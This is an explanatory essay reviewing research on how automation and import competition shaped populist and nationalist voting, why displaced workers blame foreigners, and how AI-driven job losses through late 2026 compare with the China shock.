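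Anelli and colleagues review other research finding that workers exposed to automation wanted more redistribution, so the left's failure to benefit needs explaining. Stanig suspects that part of the answer is the decline of trade unions, which had long connected factory workers to left-wing parties. In a later study of 15 countries, Anelli and co-authors found that the share of workers in unions fell in regions with more robots. The share fell because jobs moved to industries where unions had always been weak. There was no clear evidence that unions shrank within the industries that adopted robots.

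Robots and Chinese imports spread at about the same time, so an apparent effect of one could be due to the other. When Anelli and colleagues estimated both effects together, the effect of robots hardly changed. The effect of Chinese imports was small and not statistically significant, probably because the period included the collapse of trade in 2008 and 2009. In the years before the crisis, both robots and imports raised the radical right's vote.

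### Robots and the 2016 American election

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) compared 3,108 US counties by how fast robots had spread in each area's industries between 2011 and 2015, and by how Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2016 differed from Mitt Romney's in 2012. Trump's gain over Romney was 1.33 points larger in a county at the 75th percentile of robot growth than in one at the 25th.

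Much of that gap reflects other differences between the counties. It shrinks to about 0.4 points after comparing only counties in the same state and adjusting for demographics, industry, Chinese imports and the share of jobs that follow set procedures or could move abroad. Using each area's industries in 1980 as an instrument raises it to about 0.9 points. A second instrument, based on European robot use, gave a much larger estimate, but it predicted American robot use so poorly that the result is nearly useless.

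Frey and colleagues also calculated that Clinton would have won if robot exposure had grown 95% less in the years before the election. Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania would have gone to her, Pennsylvania by about a hundredth of a percentage point. This calculation uses the higher estimate, from the 1980 instrument. With the lower one, only Michigan would have gone to Clinton, and Trump would still have won the election.

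Autor and colleagues' similar calculation for imports could also be right, because the election was close enough for either robots or imports to have changed the result. Trump hardly mentioned technology during the campaign, so any voters hurt by robots were responding to a candidate who promised to bring back factory jobs.

### Workers who kept their jobs

The workers who turned to the populist right were mostly those who still had their jobs. In *The Declining Middle*, Kurer (2020) followed routine workers over time in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. Their jobs consist largely of set procedures that machines can follow, such as assembly or bookkeeping. Those who stayed in routine work as it became scarcer were more likely to vote for the populist right, while those who left or lost their jobs tended to support the left or not vote at all. Kurer found that support for conservative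 and right-wing populist parties faded as soon as people left routine work, and he concluded that fear of social decline matters more than hardship.

Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024), in *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, estimate that abstention among leavers rose by between 6% and 15%. They also cite British figures showing that leavers were a minority. During the study, 64.5% of routine workers stayed in routine work and only 3.4% became unemployed. Routine employment shrank mainly because firms hired fewer new people to do it. Counting layoffs would therefore miss most of the change and most of the voters who reacted to it.

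Two other studies reached similar conclusions. *The "Losers of Automation"* (Im, Mayer and colleagues, 2019) used surveys from 11 western European countries. Among people who said they were coping on their present income, those in jobs at higher risk of automation were more likely to vote for the radical right and less likely to vote for the major right-wing parties. *Who is left behind?* traces radical-right support to a fall in people's position in the income ranking, which is different from worsening finances. For example, a bookkeeper whose pay keeps up with prices still drops in the ranking if software engineers' pay rises much faster.

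Fear may also rise with the number of robots. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* found that a one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure in Norway raised by only 2.6% the probability that workers feared being replaced by a machine. Lost status is probably not the whole explanation either, because Anelli and colleagues still found an effect of robots after adjusting for it.

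### People who gained from computers

The best contrary evidence is a study by Aina Gallego, Thomas Kurer and Nikolas Schöll of the spread of information technology in British workplaces. It found that many workers gained from the technology and moved towards mainstream parties. According to Anelli and colleagues, a 2018 draft of the study reported that educated workers in computer-intensive industries became more likely to vote Conservative and less likely to vote Labour. Workers who lost out were more likely to support the UK Independence Party, which campaigned to leave the EU, but there was too little data on them for a firm conclusion.

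This is a good reason not to assume that every new technology helps nationalists. The total effect depends on how many people win and lose and how strongly each group reacts. If computers made ten people slightly more loyal to a mainstream party for every one who left it in anger, that party would gain. The European results on computing are also weak. Anelli and colleagues found no significant effect of regional investment in information technology on votes, though their estimate was too imprecise to rule one out.

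People who lose out from technological change don't all vote the same way either. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich, 2019) combined 20 waves of an international survey and found that people exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for right-wing populists, but also more likely to vote for the mainstream left.

Educated workers may react differently if technology stops benefiting them. *Technological vulnerability among the higher educated* uses a 2022 survey and links feeling vulnerable to technology with more support for right-wing populists and less support for the left among people with higher education. The link could also arise because populist voters are gloomier about their prospects. Still, it is some evidence that education helps mainstream parties only while educated people expect to do well.

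### How automation differs from import competition

Imports and machines divide communities differently. Cheap foreign shoes can hurt nearly everyone in a shoe town, including the factory's owners. A robot may take a welder's job but raise the pay of the technician who maintains it and keep the plant competitive. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also found only limited overlap between the American areas exposed to robots and those exposed to Chinese imports. The European result remained when Anelli and colleagues left out workers in the car industry, which uses robots most intensively.

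Researchers disagree about how many jobs are lost to robots in total. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites an estimate that each robot in the United States reduces employment by three workers. In Germany, each robot removed about two manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for them. The same paper cites another estimate that robots lowered employment across European regions, while *Does robotization affect job quality?* found no significant effect on regional employment rates between 1995 and 2005. Voting still shifted, so a country can have a political reaction to machines even if total employment holds up, because the new service jobs may pay less or offer less secure contracts than the factory jobs they replaced.

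Firms that adopt robots also tend to prosper, unlike firms that lose to imports. Colantone told Bocconi University that this is a reason for optimism, because governments can use money from successful firms to compensate workers and rebuild regional economies. But that money may not reach those who lose out. During Britain's Industrial Revolution, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 14%, according to figures Frey and colleagues cite. Weavers burned factories and smashed machines, and the government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, the machine-breakers of 1811 to 1813.

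The gains from automation are also easier for a government to tax than the gains from imports. When imports replace a domestic product, shoppers at home get lower prices, but the foreign manufacturer keeps its profit. When a domestic factory installs robots, much of the profit is made at home, where the state can tax it. Anelli and colleagues report that nationalist parties have proposed taxes on companies that adopt robots, which would not require a tariff.

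AI may be partly like robots and partly like imports. A French insurer that replaces clerks with an American company's model would keep some of the savings and pay the rest to the American company every month. The clerks would lose work to a machine, as welders did to robots, but part of the gain would leave the country, as it does with imports. The French government could tax the insurer's profits far more easily than the American company's.

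## Why would workers displaced by machines blame foreigners?

Voters who lost out to robots often backed politicians who promised to deal with imports or immigrants. A common explanation is blame misattribution, which means blaming one cause, such as trade or immigration, for losses that come mainly from another, such as machines. For example, a machinist who loses a job mainly to robots might demand a tariff on Mexican parts.

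Some workers who blame trade are right. *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) cites an estimate that Chinese imports accounted for about 10% of the manufacturing jobs America lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20% with indirect effects. By that estimate, most of the factory workers who lost jobs in that decade would have been wrong to blame China, though a worker in a shoemaking town could easily have been right.

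### Why foreigners are easier to blame than machines

In *Misattributed blame*, the political scientist Nicole Wu argues that politicians gain more from blaming a foreign rival than from blaming a machine. Talk of a rival group makes people anxious whether or not the group threatens them, and anxious people are more likely to vote. In 2016 Hillary Clinton was the only major presidential candidate who acknowledged automation, and her campaign's website mentioned it just six times. In *Why Populists Neglect Automation*, Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted Donald Trump's tweets on each subject up to April 2020. At least 528 used "trade" or "tariff", and 29 used "automation", "robot" or "technology".

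Voters can also easily picture how a tariff or a border wall would protect jobs. A politician who wants to slow automation has to convince them that greater efficiency is undesirable and that their country should hold back while others automate.

Relocation is easier to see than automation. When a company moves a plant to Mexico, photographers can show the locked gates, but machines replace people out of public view, often when a firm stops hiring. News coverage adds to this difference. Wu cites research on more than 40 years of trade news, which found that bad news led to almost 40% more stories than good news.

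Most people like technology. In a 2011 survey, only 6.9% of Americans thought that more emphasis on developing it would be bad. People also tend to underestimate their own risk of losing work to machines. In 2016, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of the work of humans within 50 years, but four-fifths thought their own jobs would survive.

Seeing companies relocate and hearing gloomy news about trade could mislead workers about why they lost their jobs. But workers who know that a machine replaced them may still demand a tariff instead of limits on technology, because they like technology or because no politician offers to limit it. Better information could correct workers' mistaken beliefs, but it would do little to reduce this demand for tariffs.

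### The 2016 American election survey

Wu tested the idea with the 2016 American National Election Studies, a nationally representative survey. Its job categories were too broad to show who was at risk from machines, so Wu read respondents' descriptions of their work and matched each to an occupation on a detailed government list. For example, Wu classed somebody who looked after elderly people as a personal care aide. If a description fitted several occupations, Wu averaged their risk scores. The method covered 2,652 of the 2,701 people who described a current job.

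The risk scores run from 0 to 1 and come from Frey and Osborne, whose scores Anelli and colleagues also used in Europe. Frey and Osborne worked with machine-learning researchers to judge from task descriptions whether machines could do each of 70 occupations, then trained a statistical model on those judgements to score the rest. A fashion designer scores lower than a court clerk because designing clothes needs more creativity. These forecasts predate generative AI, so they may badly understate the risk to designers.

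Workers with higher scores were more likely to want less immigration and to oppose free trade agreements. Wu adjusted for education, sex, age, income, party, nationalism and attitudes to other ethnic groups, as well as import competition in the worker's industry, the number of immigrants in the district and how easily the job could move abroad. After these adjustments, the odds of a more hostile answer were about 1.4 times as high on trade, and about 1.6 times as high on immigration, for a worker with a score of 1 as for a worker with a score of 0. If 30% of the workers with the lowest score opposed trade agreements, about 37% of those with the highest would.

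The estimate for trade was more than twice as large before the adjustments, so much of the original gap reflects the kind of people who do automatable jobs. Differences the survey did not measure could explain some of the rest.

Wu found no significant link between automation risk and wanting the government to discourage offshoring, or moving work to other countries. About 70% of respondents wanted the government to discourage it and only 4% wanted encouragement, so there was little disagreement for automation risk to explain.

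To exclude workers who were defending their own jobs against imports, Wu repeated the analysis with only people whose work imports cannot replace, such as teachers, firefighters and restaurant servers. Automation risk predicted opposition to trade and immigration about as strongly as before, and it now also predicted opposition to offshoring.

This is the study's best evidence that workers blame the wrong cause, but it is more convincing for trade than for immigration, because a restaurant server may well compete with immigrants for work. The server may also have a good reason to object to trade, because a restaurant loses customers when import competition closes the local mill.

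The results for past automation are also consistent with Wu's explanation. Workers in heavily automated jobs were friendlier to trade than other workers, perhaps because those who kept such jobs had benefited from the machines. Among roughly 990 people who no longer had a job, those whose previous jobs had been more automated were more hostile to trade and immigration.

All of this evidence is correlational. The survey did not follow the same people over time, so Wu could not show that the threat of automation came before the hostility to foreigners. People who already distrusted foreigners may have been more likely to end up in automatable jobs.

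### Experiments on the cause of a layoff

An experiment can avoid this problem by giving people different information at random. In 2018 Di Tella and Rodrik had Americans read a short news story about a garment plant that was about to close, with 900 jobs at risk. The versions differed only in the reason for the closure, and a control group read about the same plant with no closure. Readers then chose whether the government should do nothing, give the workers financial help or restrict garment imports. The results cover 5,685 people.

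| Reason for the closure | Share who chose import restrictions |
|---|---|
| No closure (control group) | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology | 16% |
| Falling demand | 17% |
| Production moving to France | 25% |
| Production moving to Cambodia | 31% |

Support for import restrictions rose by about 6 points even when the story named new technology as the threat to the plant. Mistaken belief about the cause cannot explain that increase, so readers seem to have wanted the restrictions as a substitute remedy. The increase was much smaller than the 21 points for Cambodia. Falling demand had about the same effect as technology, which suggests that some readers wanted to save the plant and did not care much what threatened it. Readers also had no option to limit automation, so those who wanted to keep the jobs could choose only import restrictions.

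In the control group, 68% chose financial help. The stories about relocation abroad reduced support for financial help, and only the story about bad management clearly increased it. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that readers did not want to reward incompetent managers with a tariff, which helps employers as well as workers.

The response to technology also depended on politics. The story about technology raised support for import restrictions by 8 points among Trump supporters and had no effect on Clinton supporters. A story about relocation abroad raised support in both groups, and made Clinton supporters as protectionist as Trump supporters who had not read about a closure. The relocation story raised support by roughly 20 points among people without postgraduate degrees and by about 8 points among those with them, though the smaller effect could be due to chance. Many of the people whose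 work AI can do are highly educated, so they may be harder to turn against trade than garment workers were.

Another political scientist, Baobao Zhang, ran three studies on whether learning about automation would change Americans' views on trade and immigration. According to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019), people kept their views even after seeing evidence that automation was by far the greater risk to jobs. *No rage against machines* (2019), a summary from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, adds that awareness of automation did not raise support for policies to prepare workers for it. Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason people supported Trump, and that some may instead have felt threatened by immigrants and foreign workers.

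Zhang's result is strong evidence that facts alone will not redirect blame. It is weaker evidence that automation has no effect on hostility to foreigners, because the information could have made some people more afraid for their jobs, and therefore more hostile, while showing others that foreigners were not the main problem. If hostility rose by 3 points in half the sample and fell by 3 points in the other half, the average would not change.

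A later experiment supports this possibility. Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, argues that Americans who like technology but worry about jobs support policies against outsiders instead of limits on technology. Participants' responses depended on their party. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) review this experiment and several others in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, and report that reminders of automation had no clear effect on policy preferences overall. News about automation may therefore push some partisans towards nationalist policies without changing most people's views.

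### Nationalists who want to protect their own machines

Chaudoin and Mangini doubt that voters are confused, since people tend to understand things that directly affect their work. They explain the focus on trade with a model in which an economic shock makes a country richer but harms some of its people. With the numbers they use as an illustration, the two groups' incomes are

winners' income = 10 + 1.25 × gain − transfer

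losers' income = 10 − 0.25 × gain + the part of the transfer that reaches them

If the gain is 10 and the government does nothing, the winners have 22.5 and the losers have 7.5. To raise the losers to 8.5, the government could block part of the shock with a tariff or a limit on automation, which would cut the gain to 6 and cost the winners 5. It could instead tax the winners and pay the losers. This would cost the winners only about 1.7, even though the model includes some money lost in the transfer.

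A voter who cares only about incomes would choose transfers to displaced workers over tariffs or limits on robots. An economic nationalist also wants the country to be self-sufficient, so they have another reason to favor a tariff, because it reduces imports. An American nationalist also has another reason to oppose limits on American robots, because they weaken an industry that makes the country strong. The same nationalist may therefore want a tariff after a plant moves abroad but unemployment benefits after a plant automates. A politician can unite these voters by attacking imports, but not by attacking automation, which divides them.

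Chaudoin and Mangini tested the model in the autumn of 2020 with 3,154 Americans, who read about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version of the story, the plant was moving work abroad, moving it to another state, installing technology from American firms, or installing technology from European and Asian firms. The version about foreign technology included a picture of the headquarters of the Chinese company Alibaba. Participants then rated their support for three responses from 0 to 100, and the researchers calculated each response's share of the person's total support.

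When the technology was American, about 40% of support went to unemployment benefits, 32% to tariffs on cars and 28% to limits on automation. When it was foreign, the share for limits on automation was 2.3 points higher and the share for benefits was 2.1 points lower. The share for tariffs was almost the same.

These shifts are small, perhaps partly because only 63% of participants could later identify the cause of the layoffs. They fit the model, since people were more willing to restrict machines when foreigners made them. But they don't show that American automation leaves support for tariffs unchanged, because every participant read about layoffs, so there was no comparison group.

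### Whether politicians can change the target

If parties never campaign on automation, voters may blame trade mainly because that is what politicians talk about. *Who Can Assert Ownership Over Automation* (Borwein, Bonikowski and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when politicians do talk about automation. In ten countries, participants read excerpts from candidates' speeches that promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changing consumer demand. Some speeches added populist language, and some added both populist and ethno-nationalist language, which defines the nation by ethnicity.

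Participants were less supportive of protecting workers from technology than from the other two threats, which helps explain why politicians prefer to campaign on offshoring. But workers who felt vulnerable to technology liked all the speeches about it, including those without nationalist language. A candidate can therefore appeal to these workers without blaming foreigners, although blaming foreigners doesn't seem to put them off.

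Magistro and colleagues tested whether people would accept automation more readily if they knew its benefits. In March 2022 they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States. One group read only about lost jobs and wages at a firm adopting new technology. A second group also read, in general terms, that some jobs would appear and prices might fall. A third group saw specific figures for jobs, wages and prices.

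On a five-point fairness scale, the firm's decision scored an average of 3.23 with costs alone, 3.68 with the general description of benefits and 3.37 with the figures. Price cuts mattered most, with an average of 3.52 when the technology halved the product's price and 3.19 when the price stayed the same.

The information did not change which policies people wanted. All three groups most favoured retraining, and restrictions on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular of eight options. This experiment doesn't contradict Di Tella and Rodrik, because everybody in it read about automation, so it could show whether hearing about benefits changes the demand for trade restrictions but not whether hearing about automation does. Its results still count somewhat against the idea that automation produces a general demand for protection, since people who had just read about job losses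 preferred almost every other remedy.

### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

In 2016, only three of the 3,650 people whose answers Wu examined mentioned automation or technology when asked to name the country's most important problem. Because so few voters were thinking about machines, politicians could easily offer them another explanation for job losses. AI is now prominent in the news, and many people can name the companies that make it and the executives who run them. Newsday's description of popular anger at technology barons suggests that people can now blame well-known figures in the AI industry, as they never could with robot makers.

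Workers should therefore be less likely to mistake the cause of job losses with AI than they were with robots. A copywriter whose employer buys a chatbot and then cuts the writing team will know what happened. But graduates who can't find a job could still accept whatever explanation a politician offers. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy and found limited knowledge of AI and automation alongside widespread pessimism about jobs. AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in these countries, and many worried voters there have not settled on anyone to blame.

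People's liking for technology may extend to AI. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 British adults of working age. Those who used generative AI became more positive about it and did not feel more at risk. They also became more supportive of progressive social policy. Participants used a helpful tool only briefly, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who lose work to AI. It does suggest that someone can like AI and still want help from the state, and a nationalist party would have to persuade that person to want a border measure instead.

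It is also easier to imagine simple remedies against AI than it was against robots. A politician can promise to block a local data centre or to require banks to have a person answer the phone. If such promises become common, fewer voters will want tariffs as a substitute.

### Foreign targets that remain

Nationalists could still blame foreign AI companies, outsourced workers or immigrants on work visas. Foreign companies are harder to blame in the United States, where many of the leading developers are American. American nationalists who want their country to win in AI have the same reason to spare these firms that the nationalists Chaudoin and Mangini describe had to spare American robot makers. Chaudoin and Mangini's model predicts that if Chinese AI began to replace American workers, nationalists would support limits on automation in general, including limits on American technology.

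In most other countries the leading models are foreign and part of the savings goes abroad, so workers who blamed a foreign company would be partly right. Nationalists in France, for example, also have less reason to tolerate AI because they have a smaller domestic industry to protect. They could demand limits on AI for nationalist reasons, and those limits would mainly affect companies from the United States, which any major AI agreement would probably need to include.

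Outsourced workers are probably the easiest foreigners to blame for job losses involving AI. A company might close a call centre in Ohio and open a smaller one in Manila, where each agent uses AI to handle twice as many customers. Both AI and relocation would have caused the layoffs, so a politician who blamed only the move to Manila would be partly right. Most Americans in Wu's data already opposed offshoring, and in Di Tella and Rodrik's survey, support for import restrictions was highest when respondents were told that a plant had moved to a poor country. American legislators have written bills that link AI to offshoring. But AI may replace many overseas contractors before it replaces staff at home, which would make the contractors harder to blame.

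Professionals who lose work to AI might plausibly blame visa holders. The American H-1B visa lets employers hire foreign specialists, many of them in software, where AI can do a growing share of the work. If a company announces layoffs and visa applications in the same month, its former staff can blame the foreign hires, even if AI was the larger cause. However, in the closest experimental evidence, restricting skilled immigration was among the least popular responses that Magistro and colleagues tested. They ran that survey in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and it described a manufacturer whose assembly workers lost their jobs while its skilled staff became more valuable.

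## Is AI displacing enough workers to cause a comparable shock?

By late 2026, AI had probably displaced far fewer Americans than Chinese imports did, and the clearest signs of its effect were in reduced hiring of young people. The number of workers it displaces each month may not be far below the rate for Chinese imports, but nobody has cleanly separated AI's effect from other changes in office work after the pandemic.

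### The national figures

The American unemployment rate fell to 4.0% in November 2026 because about 178,000 people left the labour force, as Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed, and the labour force has shrunk by a million in a year. Employers also cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000.

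Weak hiring alone is poor evidence that AI is displacing workers. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that net immigration is close to zero, so the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month is enough to keep unemployment steady. Low immigration may also matter politically, because immigrants are harder to blame when few are arriving. But in Britain, hostility to immigration was not clearly related to how many immigrants lived in a region.

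AI also creates jobs, though mostly for workers other than those it displaces. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman Sachs economists estimate construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 above its normal trend. Guastella (2026), in *What's the truth about the blue-collar job 'boom'?*, describes an analysis suggesting that Americans without degrees may have their best job market in years. The China shock hit these workers hardest, so the people who reacted to it have less to be angry about now. But construction jobs end when the building is finished. If investment in AI stopped, the layoffs would hit electricians and steelworkers, who have more in common with the victims of the China shock than graphic designers do.

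### Announced layoffs and missing jobs

Goldman also counted 208,000 announced layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. The count leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that firms never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. It could also include layoffs that AI didn't cause, since an executive might rather blame AI than admit that sales are poor.

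The monthly figures are erratic. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 planned cuts attributed to AI in May 2026, about 40% of all cuts announced that month, but only 1,265 in October. AI's ability to replace workers did not decline that sharply over the summer, so either a few large announcements fell close together or companies changed how they explained their cuts.

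The Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a non-profit that funds retraining, extended the 2005–2019 trend in white-collar employment to 2026 and compared it with actual employment. The trend implied about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 or so of the gap is growth that didn't happen. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

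This estimate depends heavily on the trend. If white-collar employment would have grown 0.3 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, the expected total would be about 700,000 lower, and nearly half of the gap would disappear. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The Burning Glass Institute is much more confident on its website, where it subtitles the report "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers". RAISE US also has a reason to look for problems that training can solve, and its partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic, as Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace*. The 1.5 million figure is closer to an upper limit on AI's effect on white-collar jobs than to an estimate of it.

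Goldman estimated from its model that, as of June 2026, AI was causing a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in affected industries. In August the bank called the effects "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". Wilkins (2026) reports in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* that by late October the bank's analysts saw the effects spreading beyond technology firms to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

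### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP on millions of American workers up to June 2026. The study found no widespread displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

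The 19% figure measures how far employment of young workers in exposed occupations has fallen behind that in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. For example, if each group had 100 workers when ChatGPT appeared, and the less exposed group has since grown to 110 while the exposed group has shrunk to 89, the exposed group is 19% smaller than the other, although it has lost only 11 jobs. Most of the gap comes from reduced hiring.

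The gap was 15% in July 2025 and has widened as AI use has spread. One would expect this if AI were the cause, but the researchers don't present the gap as a causal estimate. According to *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the study, they caution that the gap shrinks after adjusting for education, that part of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and that it is larger in ADP's data than in some national surveys.

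Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no such deterioration in national household survey data for June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but that broader rate did not rise significantly either.

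Both studies could be right, because a computer science graduate who ends up managing a café would be missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data but counted as employed in the household survey. Such graduates would matter politically, since studies of earlier automation linked radical-right support more to falling status than to unemployment.

Others doubt that AI explains much of young graduates' trouble in the job market. McKinsey cites economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who attribute much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment to remote work, which makes novices harder to train. Fairlie and Wu also found some link between unemployment in 2026 and jobs that people can do from home.

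### Why it is hard to assign a job to AI

A hypothetical insurer hired 20 graduates a year until 2022 but only 10 in 2026. Over that time, borrowing became more expensive and the firm bought an AI system that drafts claims reports. Nobody lost a job, and no record exists of the ten people who would have joined. Even a perfect record would not show how many of the missing jobs to attribute to AI, because the causes overlap. If expensive borrowing alone would have cut hiring to 14, and AI alone would also have cut it to 14, then AI accounts for six of the missing jobs when its effect is measured alone, but only four when measured on top of the effect of borrowing costs.

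The timing makes it harder to tell how many job losses AI has caused. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, as interest rates were rising and firms were regretting how many people they had hired during the pandemic. Falling demand can't be the whole explanation, because finance, information and professional services have kept growing while losing jobs since late 2022, according to Axios' *Rough time for office workers* (2026). But a firm that hired too many people in 2021 can also produce more with fewer workers, with or without AI.

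Comparing occupations doesn't separate AI's effect from other causes either. Software jobs are highly exposed to AI, but they also boomed in the pandemic and are easy to do from home. Researchers who studied the China shock could use Chinese exports to other rich countries to isolate the part of the rise in imports that was caused by changes in China. AI use in other rich countries would be a weaker instrument, because their technology firms went through the same hiring boom and rise in interest rates.

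A firm may also cut staff to pay for AI that does not do their work. Andy Challenger, of the layoff-tracking firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, argued in April that spending on AI was using up money for jobs, whether or not AI was replacing the workers. If a company dismisses recruiters to pay for data centres, this is not AI displacement in the strict sense, but the recruiters will probably still blame AI.

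### How the two shocks compare

Acemoglu, Autor and co-authors (2016) estimated in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s* that competition from China eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. About a million were factory jobs, and the rest were at suppliers and other businesses that depended on the factories or their workers. Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2021) followed the affected areas until 2019 in *On the Persistence of the China Shock*.

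| | China shock in the United States | AI in the United States, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost | 2.0–2.4 million | 208,000 announced layoffs; 1.5 million "missing" white-collar jobs from all causes |
| Speed | About 14,000–17,000 a month over 12 years | About 11,000 a month, by Goldman's model |
| Place | Factory towns, many in the South and Midwest | Office work, mostly in large cities |
| Duration | Local employment still depressed in 2019, nine years after the shock levelled off | Too early to know |

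At 11,000 jobs a month, AI would take 15 to 18 years to remove as many jobs as Chinese imports did, but the pace may not stay constant. The Goldman economist Joseph Briggs found that firms automate mainly when the economy weakens (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The share of Americans in routine jobs held steady in good years, fell in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point rise in national unemployment.

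A recession would therefore probably bring many AI layoffs at once. It would also give voters several things to blame, including the government, foreign competitors and AI. A nationalist politician would have more angry voters to appeal to and more freedom to choose which of these to blame.

Briggs expects AI to eventually displace up to 9% of workers, which he earlier put at about 15 million people over a decade. That is six or seven times the number of jobs lost to the China shock, but the China figure is a net loss, while Briggs's includes people who would move to new jobs. In June he described them as workers the economy would reallocate.

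The geographic concentration of job losses may matter more for politics than their total number. If 10,000 people lose their jobs in a county with 50,000 workers, one worker in five is out of work and shops start to close. In a metropolitan area with 5 million workers, the same loss affects one worker in 500, and most of their neighbours will not notice. Scattered losses should therefore produce a weaker regional backlash than Chinese imports did.

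However, people also learn about the economy from outside their neighbourhoods. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, draws on research by Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, who argue that voters judge the national economy by how people like themselves are doing. A lawyer in Denver may worry when New York law firms stop hiring juniors, and parents in a small town will notice when a daughter with a degree moves back home.

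The losses from Chinese imports lasted because many workers neither found new jobs nor moved away. Among American-born workers, only those aged 25 to 39 left the exposed areas in significant numbers. Young graduates tend to move more readily than older factory workers, so AI may leave fewer permanently depressed places. But Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that Goldman found job searches take about five weeks longer after AI-related losses, and that people aged 35 and over suffer most. This is compatible with the payroll study because few experienced workers seem to lose jobs to AI, though those who do may take a long time to recover.

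### Who is exposed, and where

*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* cites Anthropic figures in which computer programmers, customer service representatives and data entry workers are among the occupations most exposed to AI, while cooks, mechanics and bartenders have almost no exposure. Five states account for about half of American use of Anthropic's Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. But heavy use is an imperfect guide to future losses, because a programmer who uses Claude all day may be earning more because of it. Simpler jobs may also disappear before complex ones, since it is hard to automate every task in a complex job.

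Exposure to AI in Europe is wider than these American examples suggest. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026), a European Commission working paper, linked 352 AI benchmarks to the tasks of 127 occupations. It found that exposure has risen steeply in all categories of work but remains higher in skilled jobs than in elementary ones. About one worker in four worldwide has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, according to an International Labour Organization study cited in *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice* (Greathouse, 2026). The study concluded that AI was more likely to change these jobs than to replace them.

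Educated city-dwellers have been less inclined than factory workers to support the radical right, which should weaken a nationalist response to AI job loss, at least at first. The reaction of applicants who are never hired is harder to predict. They have no shared workplace and usually no union, which makes them difficult to organise. They also don't know why nobody hired them, so it is unclear whom or what they will blame.

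The closest parallel to the China shock may be outside the rich countries. India's technology and outsourcing industry employs more than five million people, and call centres and back offices in the Philippines employ nearly two million. Much of this work is customer service, data entry and routine programming, and it is concentrated in cities such as Bengaluru and Manila. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses a contract to a chatbot made in San Francisco has lost work to a foreign product, just as a furniture maker in North Carolina lost work to Chinese imports. Rich countries could face less domestic anger over such losses because the affected workers don't vote there. Nationalists in India and the Philippines, however, would be able to blame foreign companies accurately.

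### Three views of what comes next

Tawil sorts the forecasts into three camps. The alarmed camp expects AI to replace a large share of white-collar workers within about a decade. This would require AI to be able to do most of the tasks in most white-collar jobs, employers to adopt it quickly and dismiss people, and new jobs to fail to make up the difference. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years.

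Some people expect the change to take several decades. They argue that AI does not learn on the job as people do, that somebody has to check its work for errors, and that companies are slow to reorganise. If a system is right 99% of the time but nobody knows which 1% is wrong, a lawyer may still have to read everything. Companies took more than forty years to reorganise their factories around electricity.

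Optimists expect AI to create more work than it removes. If AI makes software or health care cheaper, people may buy much more of it, and consumers may spend what they save on services that they want from a human. David Autor, who co-wrote the China shock estimates, thinks AI could help restore middle-class work, but he presents this as a possibility that depends on how society uses AI, not as a forecast.

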